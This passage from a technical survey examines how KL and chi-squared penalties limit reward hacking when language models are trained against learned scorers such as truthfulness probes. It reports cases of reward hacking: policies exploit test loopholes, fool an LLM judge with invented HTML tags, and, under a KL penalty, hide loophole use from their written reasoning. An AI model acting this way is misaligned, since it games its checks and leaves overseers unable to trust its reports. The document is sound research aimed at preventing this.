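The guarantee disappears once the limit reaches ln(1/q), the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can produce only the fooling text. That is 4.61 nats when q is 1% and 1.61 nats when q is 20%. The guarantee is even weaker for falsehoods as a whole. The reference model in the example is wrong 40% of the time, and a policy within 0.5 nats of it could be wrong about 88% of the time.

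These are worst cases. The best policy at β = 0.1 is also 0.50 nats from the reference model, but it gives probe-fooling answers only 3.6% of the time. Most of its divergence comes from replacing plain falsehoods with true answers, which raises the score much more per nat. A policy that used the whole 0.5 nats to produce probe-fooling answers would have a mean score of only about 0.67. If a probe scores the common errors correctly, training therefore favours correcting them over fooling the probe, at least until those errors run out.

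A less truthful reference model makes the penalised policy less truthful too. If the reference model gave true answers 30% of the time, plain falsehoods 65% and falsehoods that fool the probe 5%, the best policy with the same probe and penalty (β = 0.1) would be truthful 73% of the time instead of 96%.

The objective averages the KL divergence over prompts, so limiting it limits only the average rate at which the policy produces text that fools the probe. A policy could match the reference model exactly on nine prompts out of ten and diverge from it by 4.61 nats on the tenth. Its average divergence would be 0.46 nats, which is within the limit, but it would always give the probe-fooling answer on the tenth prompt. If the probe's errors are concentrated on one topic, such as medicine, the average divergence can be small even when the probe fails completely on that topic.

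A penalty also limits the KL divergence, though loosely. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective must satisfy KL ≤ (gain in mean score)/β. In the example, the mean score starts at 0.59 and can't exceed 1, so the gain is at most 0.41. The KL is therefore at most 0.41 nats at β = 1, but the limit at β = 0.1 is 4.1 nats, which allows almost any amount of fooling text.

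### When extreme errors are not rare enough

Unlike the scores considered so far, the outputs of many reward models have no fixed maximum, and for these a KL penalty can fail in a more extreme way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. They consider the case where X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Enormous errors are then rare, but not as rare as under a normal distribution.

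The main result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that if the reward has a heavy-tailed distribution under the reference model, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. A policy can therefore appear to improve without limit while staying almost identical to the reference model.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and a constant c, then scaling up the probability of all responses with rewards above t until it totals c/t. These responses each have a reward of at least t, so together they raise the mean reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability of such responses under the reference model. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as t increases. The table compares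 a heavy tail with an exponential one for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if P(t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward shrinks as the chosen responses become more extreme, whereas with the exponential tail it stays at about 10 nats.

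The construction carries over to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text. Scaling each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward adds no KL divergence beyond the change in the distribution of rewards. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true utility is light-tailed, its mean approaches the reference model's value as the divergence goes to zero. Together, these results mean that the measured reward can go to infinity while true utility ends up no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

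The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that when training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow very large, and true utility may then grow as well. They are more worried about training with a cap on the divergence. Under a cap, a policy that already gets huge rewards from occasional extreme responses can gain more by making those responses more extreme than by improving the ordinary ones, so they think true utility would probably end up near its starting value.

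### The more hopeful result and its assumption

The paper proves nearly the opposite for light-tailed errors. Suppose the error X and the true utility V are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. Then the best policy's mean true utility goes to infinity as the penalty's weight β goes to zero, because very high rewards are reliable enough signs of high utility under these conditions.

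The same division appears if the developer drops the KL penalty and keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the mean utility of the kept responses returns to its original value as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the mean utility grows without bound. The tails of the error therefore matter whenever responses are selected by score, and replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance might not solve the problem.

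Independence means that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the response is. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and that natural-looking replacements for it are too weak. In one of their counterexamples, the true utility V follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a larger variance than V, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and the reward is correct on average at every level of quality. Even so, almost all the very highest rewards come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher rewards can't push the average V above 1.

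To find out which case applies in practice, they measured the rewards given by two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's rewards on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

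Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an automated search for token sequences with high Starling reward. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats from Llama. Producing it that often would raise mean reward by less than 0.03, a gain that any ordinary KL penalty would far outweigh.

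This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that neither model offers enormous rewards at low KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Experiments with learned reward models have also found overoptimisation, which the theorem for light-tailed error would rule out if its assumptions held. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility aren't independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked.

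### What changes when the score lies between 0 and 1

A probe that outputs a probability can't give an enormous reward, because its error is never larger than 1. The theorem about infinite reward therefore doesn't apply to it, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. They warn that clipping rewards would teach a stock-trading agent, for example, to ignore huge gains and losses. Bounding the reward does little harm for truthfulness, because a statement that is either true or false has no such extremes.

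A bounded score also makes very small divergences safe. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 to √(KL/2). At 0.01 nats, neither the mean score nor the share of true answers can change by more than about 7 percentage points. This limit loosens quickly, reaching 50 points at 0.5 nats.

This does not prevent the failure in the three-answer example, where every score lies between 0 and 1 and the policy still ends up giving probe-fooling answers 98% of the time. When the score is heavy-tailed, the policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. With a bounded score, the policy has to move several nats to be corrupted, but the reward gained still exceeds the KL penalty whenever β is small.

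The favourable theorem doesn't apply either. If truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, true utility has an upper limit, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also requires the probe's error to be independent of true utility, which is impossible unless the probe is perfect. A score between 0 and 1 can only be too low for a true answer or too high for a false one, so the direction of the error depends on whether the answer is true. Neither theorem therefore predicts what training will do when a probe is used in this way. The outcome depends on which responses the probe scores highest and how common they are under the reference model.

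The bound applies only if the reward is the probability itself. A developer who rewards the probe's raw total, w·h + b, loses that ceiling. The same can happen when the probe only labels preference data, as in Cundy and Gleave's design, because the policy then trains against a separate reward model whose output may have no fixed range. Kwa and colleagues also argue that if the developer applies a bounded function to the average of an unbounded, heavy-tailed reward, instead of to the reward for each response, the near-optimal policies are the bad ones. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the bounded value, so the policy does best by cutting its KL divergence towards zero while relying on a few extreme responses to keep the average high.

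### Penalising chi-squared divergence instead

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so it charges relatively little for making rare text common. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x)² / π₀(y|x) − 1

In the three-answer example, the chi-squared divergence for the best policy at β = 0.1 is 0.964²/0.60 + 0.0358²/0.01 − 1, or about 0.68, leaving out the plain falsehoods because they contribute almost nothing. At β = 0.01 it is about 95. The KL divergence rises ninefold between the two policies, while chi-squared rises about 140-fold. Nearly all of the chi-squared increase comes from the fooling text.

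A limit on chi-squared therefore gives a stronger guarantee about rare text. If text has probability q under the reference model, a policy within a chi-squared limit C can produce it at most q + √(C · q · (1 − q)) of the time. The β = 0.1 policy just about meets both a chi-squared limit of 0.68 and a KL limit of 0.5 nats. For text with q = 1%, the chi-squared limit allows at most about 9% and the KL limit 22%. For text with a probability of one in a million, the limits allow 0.08% and about 5%, respectively.

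Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the reference model's own responses. They then prove, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that for any policy

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in score)/σ_score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where σ_true and σ_score are the standard deviations under the reference model. The theorem requires that the policy never produce a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

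In the three-answer example, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, the correlation ρ is 0.975, σ_true is 0.490 and σ_score is 0.391. At β = 0.1 the score gain is 0.314, or 0.803 standard deviations, and the term under the root subtracts 0.183. Dividing the remaining 0.620 by ρ and multiplying by σ_true gives a truthfulness gain of at least 0.31, so the policy must be truthful at least 91% of the time.

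| β | χ² | Guaranteed share of true answers | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 1% | 2% |

The guarantee is close to the true value in every row, and it shows that the policies in the last two rows may be worse than the reference model despite their higher scores. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference model's level. They propose training to maximise the score minus σ_score · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ², which a developer could do if they knew ρ. In the example, the multiplier is 0.087, and the resulting policy is truthful about 98% of the time.

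ρ is hard to estimate from a small sample. In a sample of 50 reference responses, there is a 60% chance that none fools the probe. The sample would then contain only true answers scored at 0.90 and plain falsehoods scored at 0.10, so the measured correlation would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the sample including the rare errors the penalty is meant to control. It also doesn't ensure any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases in which some policy is better than the reference model but the formula never certifies a better policy.

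A second argument concerns reward errors caused by too little data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how far the best policy can move from the reference model under a KL penalty alone and with a chi-squared penalty added. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty alone can let a response become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to roughly 1 + R/β. For a score between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11, ignoring constant factors.

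An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference between the KL penalty and the combined penalty. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, and a common but worthless answer otherwise. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither rare answer, and the fitted reward can then swap their values. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, or about 0.03, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the combined penalty. Raising β enough to prevent this would keep the KL policy too close to the reference model, which gives the common worthless answer nearly half the time.

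Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built in. They prove that, with a suitable penalty strength β, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. With enough data, the learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose responses the reference model produces reasonably often. However, the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that the class of models being trained includes the ideal policy and that the rewards implied by those models are bounded.

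The most important assumption for truthfulness probes is that the preferences come from the true reward, with only random noise. If a probe supplies the labels and consistently rates a certain kind of falsehood too highly, the theorem guarantees a policy that does well by those labels. More data would not help, because the new labels would contain the same error.

A chi-squared penalty is no better than a KL penalty at separating true answers from probe-fooling ones, since neither uses any information about truth. It does change how quickly the policy moves as β falls. The next table gives the share of true answers in the three-answer example when the penalty is β/2 times chi-squared, which matches Huang and colleagues' definition of the divergence.

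| β | True answers with a KL penalty | True answers with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 20% |

The chi-squared policy also fails, but at a β about twelve times smaller. Once a policy no longer produces plain falsehoods, its mean score alone determines the mix of the two remaining kinds of answer, so two policies with the same mean score are equally truthful whichever penalty was used. If many kinds of text could fool the probe, the chi-squared penalty would also steer the policy away from the rarest of them.

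The experiments are consistent with χPO's penalty being easier to set than DPO's, but not much better when both are set well. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%.

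Laidlaw and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training with no penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop at their best coefficients, with a median true reward over five runs of 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference is weak evidence that chi-squared achieves a higher reward, because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients.

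These guarantees are based on comparing distributions over whole responses to a prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when an agent acts in several steps, staying close to the reference model at each step isn't enough, because a small change in one action can lead to situations that the reference model rarely reaches. They prove that almost any penalty on the step-by-step choices can fail in this way, including one based on chi-squared, and recommend penalising the change in how often the agent visits each situation. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they can differ once a model uses tools or holds long conversations.

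## Experiments on KL penalties with other learned reward models

Few researchers have trained a policy on a truthfulness probe's score, but many have trained policies on reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Like probes, these reward models learn from a limited set of labelled texts, then score responses that drift away from those texts as the policy trains. Experiments with them show how a KL penalty works over a full training run, though only some of the results carry over to truthfulness.

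### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses at many stages of training, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of responses written by the policy. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and held back another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

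The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The initial policy's score is set to zero. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gains 0.75 at 1 nat of KL divergence, reaches a peak gain of 1 at 4 nats, and falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats and to 0 at 16.

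Under these formulas, optimising slightly past the peak loses little of the gain. At twice the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n sampling keeps 83% of the maximum gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92%. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. DPO's built-in KL penalty therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

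Better reward models made the decline slower. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

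The fall in the gold score also says something about the proxy's errors. If they were independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score on average. The gain would just be smaller than it looked, by a factor of

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the proxy's noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of the apparent gain would be real. Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

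Aouad and colleagues studied how far optimisation should go for a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, a larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

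The peak gold scores followed √ln M closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that the proxy's errors come from missing data or random noise, so it doesn't cover a probe with consistently wrong labels.

### The KL penalty compared with early stopping

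A developer can limit the KL divergence without a penalty by ending training early. To compare the two methods, Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several values of the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same for every β. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they compare its effect on the gold score to that of early stopping.

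The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the penalised policy was better. Because of this gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that stopping at a KL threshold is an implicit form of KL regularisation. It also notes that the higher proxy scores show the penalised runs learned a different policy. Two policies with the same average quality could still make different mistakes.

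Others disagree with the basic finding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence. Some newer experiments also favour the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate in training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers.

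| Training method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points to the result of early stopping alone. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared policies at equal KL divergence, while these figures compare each method's best result at any divergence. The search over values of β also gave the penalised method more chances to do well. Still, the results suggest that the penalty does more than early stopping.

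### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A penalty can also be too weak to keep a policy near its peak gold score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts and varied β. At β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed. At β = 0.01 it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined. By the end of training, the gold model scored the policy's summaries above human ones 21.0% of the time, up from 15.7% before reinforcement learning, but stopping at the peak would have given a better policy.

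As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. If the KL divergence of 100 is in nats, as is usual, a limit that large guarantees very little. The worst-case bound rules out only a policy that always produces text with a probability below about 10⁻⁴³ under the reference model.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives a reason why no single KL penalty strength works well. The reward model is reliable on text like its training data, which is not necessarily the same text that falls within a fixed KL divergence of the initial policy. In the paper's experiments with KL penalties of several strengths, gold reward rose steadily only close to the starting point. Its proposed method, BSPO, is meant to model the reliable region directly,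 and it avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences.

These values of β don't carry over to a probe with differently scaled scores, but the experiments show that a developer can't tell from the penalty alone whether training has passed the peak. The peak was found by checking the policy against a scorer not used in training, and a developer training on a truthfulness probe would need a similar check against known answers.

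### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and lowers the reward where they disagree. This should help because models with different random errors are unlikely to overrate the same response. Ono and colleagues summarise the two main earlier findings. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in experiments with a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited misleading features that all the members rewarded.

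Ono and colleagues' results are mixed. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by the gold model, for three of the methods they compared with standard reinforcement learning.

| Method | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Instructions: Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
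| Standard | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than standard training on all four summarisation tests and better on both instruction tests. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but using larger members did not fix the problem in the worst case. Several of the ensemble and BSPO figures come from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

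Probes need so little compute that a developer could easily run dozens of them together. Whether this would help depends on how similar their errors are. Most of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested scored compliant answers higher than true ones, so an ensemble of them would mostly agree on the wrong answer, and a penalty for disagreement would not catch the error.

SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' own method, uses just one reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. SignCert-PO works out how small a change to the reward model would move a response to the other side of the average, and gives less weight to responses for which a tiny change is enough. The reward has the form w·h + b, the same as a linear probe's raw total, so the smallest such change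 to w is

|score − group average| / distance of h from the group's average h

Suppose a response scores 0.2 above average and its activation vector is 4 units from the average vector. The smallest change in w that would bring its score down to the average is then 0.2/4, or 0.05. If the developer allows for errors in w of up to 0.02, the response keeps 1 − 0.02/0.05, or 60%, of its weight. If a change of 0.01 were enough, the weight would be −1, and training would discourage the response instead of reinforcing it.

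SignCert-PO could be applied to a linear probe with little extra work, since the activations are already available. But it only addresses fragile scores, so a falsehood that a probe rates far above the other responses would keep most of its weight. It also failed at β = 0.001, so it worked as an addition to the KL penalty, not as a replacement.

### Changing the updates instead of the reward

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and alter how the policy learns. One such method, called reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Each round between resets multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalisation, so i rounds multiply it by exp(i·r/β), as would a single round with a penalty of β/i.

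In practice, when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries, its win rate was 78.1% with resets of the reference model and 62.2% with a fixed one, and no fixed value of β matched the resets. They think the difference comes from the path training takes. After each reset, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and the reward model is more accurate there. Gradient regularisation steers the policy towards such flat regions directly by penalising large gradients, and it had the best results in their instruction-following experiments without any KL penalty. They acknowledge that it could also lead a policy to a region that is flat but wrong. A probe that consistently gives high scores to a common misconception might create such a region.

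Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of the updates. They first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits that change into separate directions ordered by size, and the method keeps the largest few as a trusted subspace. During reinforcement learning, it projects every gradient onto this subspace and discards the rest:

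G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

Here G is the gradient, the columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives the larger ones more weight.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that earned the reward without a real solution. All runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The table shows the reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
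|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Standard training exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps, so this small KL penalty gave very little protection. Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Projection kept true performance nearly constant, though with 5 or 10 directions the policy began to exploit the loophole after about 200 steps.

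Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They tested one model and one loophole, and they did not try a stronger KL penalty. The method also needs clean examples of the desired behaviour. For truthfulness, these would be questions with verified answers, and the trusted directions might not cover topics without them.

Another option is to refit the reward model on the policy's new responses. Using the reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting it k times during training would add b · d · ln k to the final gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same after each refit and that the distances covered in each round add up. They did not test this, and refitting a probe would require new truth labels in every round.

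### Why reasoning models often train without the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models with a small KL penalty or none. These models learn mostly from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a KL coefficient of β = 0.04 as common, while DAPO, a popular training recipe, omits the penalty by default. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty to let the policy move further from its starting point, whereas the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

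The case for dropping the KL penalty depends on the reward being reliable. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a score from a small language model judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows the policy's true accuracy on test problems.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
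|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

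A truthfulness probe is much more like a learned judge than a rule-based checker, because it is a learned scorer that unusual text can fool. The reasons for dropping the KL penalty in reasoning training therefore don't apply to probes. A developer who replaces the answer checker in an existing reasoning-training recipe with a probe may have no KL penalty unless they add one.

### A side effect on written reasoning

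Developers can read a model's reasoning to look for misbehaviour, but a KL penalty may make this reasoning less informative. Researchers demonstrated this with Olmo-3-32b on programming problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. In the prompt, they described three loopholes in the tests and asked the model not to use them, but they rewarded it only for passing the tests and, to a small extent, for format.

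The model learned to use the loopholes with or without a KL penalty. Across three runs, however, the penalised model's reasoning was consistently less likely to match what its code did, so it could exploit a loophole without mentioning it. Qwen-2.5-32b often did this even without a penalty, and almost always with one.

A likely explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. If the model can find the loophole without writing about it, writing about it adds no reward and increases the penalty, because the text moves further from what the reference model would write. The policy that scores best therefore cheats in its code but keeps its reasoning ordinary. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and code, and a small penalty for mismatched reasoning removed it. The models with more faithful reasoning did worse on separate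 tests of misaligned behaviour, so the original penalty's effect on reasoning was not entirely bad.

The loopholes were easy and the same on every problem, and another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. It isn't known whether the effect occurs in the training of leading commercial models. The reward in these runs came from tests, not a learned scorer, but the explanation doesn't depend on the reward's source. If a policy trained on a probe's score learned to give high-scoring falsehoods, a KL penalty could likewise keep its reasoning looking normal.

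### How far the results apply to truthfulness

Optimising against a truthfulness probe may not produce the same smooth rise and fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the initial policy's responses, so the proxies were fairly reliable at the start of training. Researchers often fit a probe to prepared statements and then apply it to free text, where it may be wrong from the start. Training could then reduce truthfulness immediately, so there would be no early gain for a KL penalty to preserve.

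Quality also changes by degrees, whereas a short factual answer is usually either true or false. A summary that is slightly too long is still useful, but if a policy replaces a true answer with a false one that scores slightly higher, the answer loses all its value.

The gold model is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues note that their design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. For the sample riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy ranked highest among ten candidates was "A sponge", which scored 0.48 on the gold model. Among 30,000 candidates, it was an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55. The gold score rose with the extra optimisation, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer. Experiments on truthfulness can avoid this problem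 by using questions with known answers.

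## Experiments that used a truth probe's score directly as the reward

In a 2023 master's dissertation at Cambridge, Macijauskas trained policies using a truth probe's score as the reward and compared their answers with known ones. The first policy learned to get higher scores by writing meaningless text. Later policies became more accurate, but only after Macijauskas restricted them to two possible answers.

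### How Macijauskas computed the reward

Macijauskas took nine public datasets of questions with a fixed set of answers and turned their examples into true and false statements. A film review, for instance, became the review followed by "This movie review is" and a sentiment label, with the label chosen at random so that about half the statements were false. A probe fitted to such statements then scored the policy's output in five steps:

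1. The policy completes a prompt, such as a review that ends with "This movie review is".
2. A template places the completed text under a question asking whether it is truthful.
3. Adding "yes" to one copy and "no" to another creates a contrast pair of the kind that Burns and colleagues introduced.
4. UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters and fixed weights, processes both copies, which gives the activations h_yes and h_no at the last token.
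5. The probe computes σ(w·(h_yes − h_no)), a number between 0 and 1.

PPO then trained the policy to maximise the probe's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the pre-trained model. The template's wording affected how well the probe worked. On a mixture of the datasets, a supervised probe's AUROC ranged from 0.784 to 0.862 across five templates.

### Higher scores for meaningless text

The first policy was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Macijauskas started with all the datasets combined and an unsupervised probe fitted by VINC, a faster method related to CCS. This probe had an AUROC of only 0.625, and training raised the mean score from 0.451 to about 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from random answers. Macijauskas then used only the film reviews, first with a VINC probe and then with a logistic regression probe.

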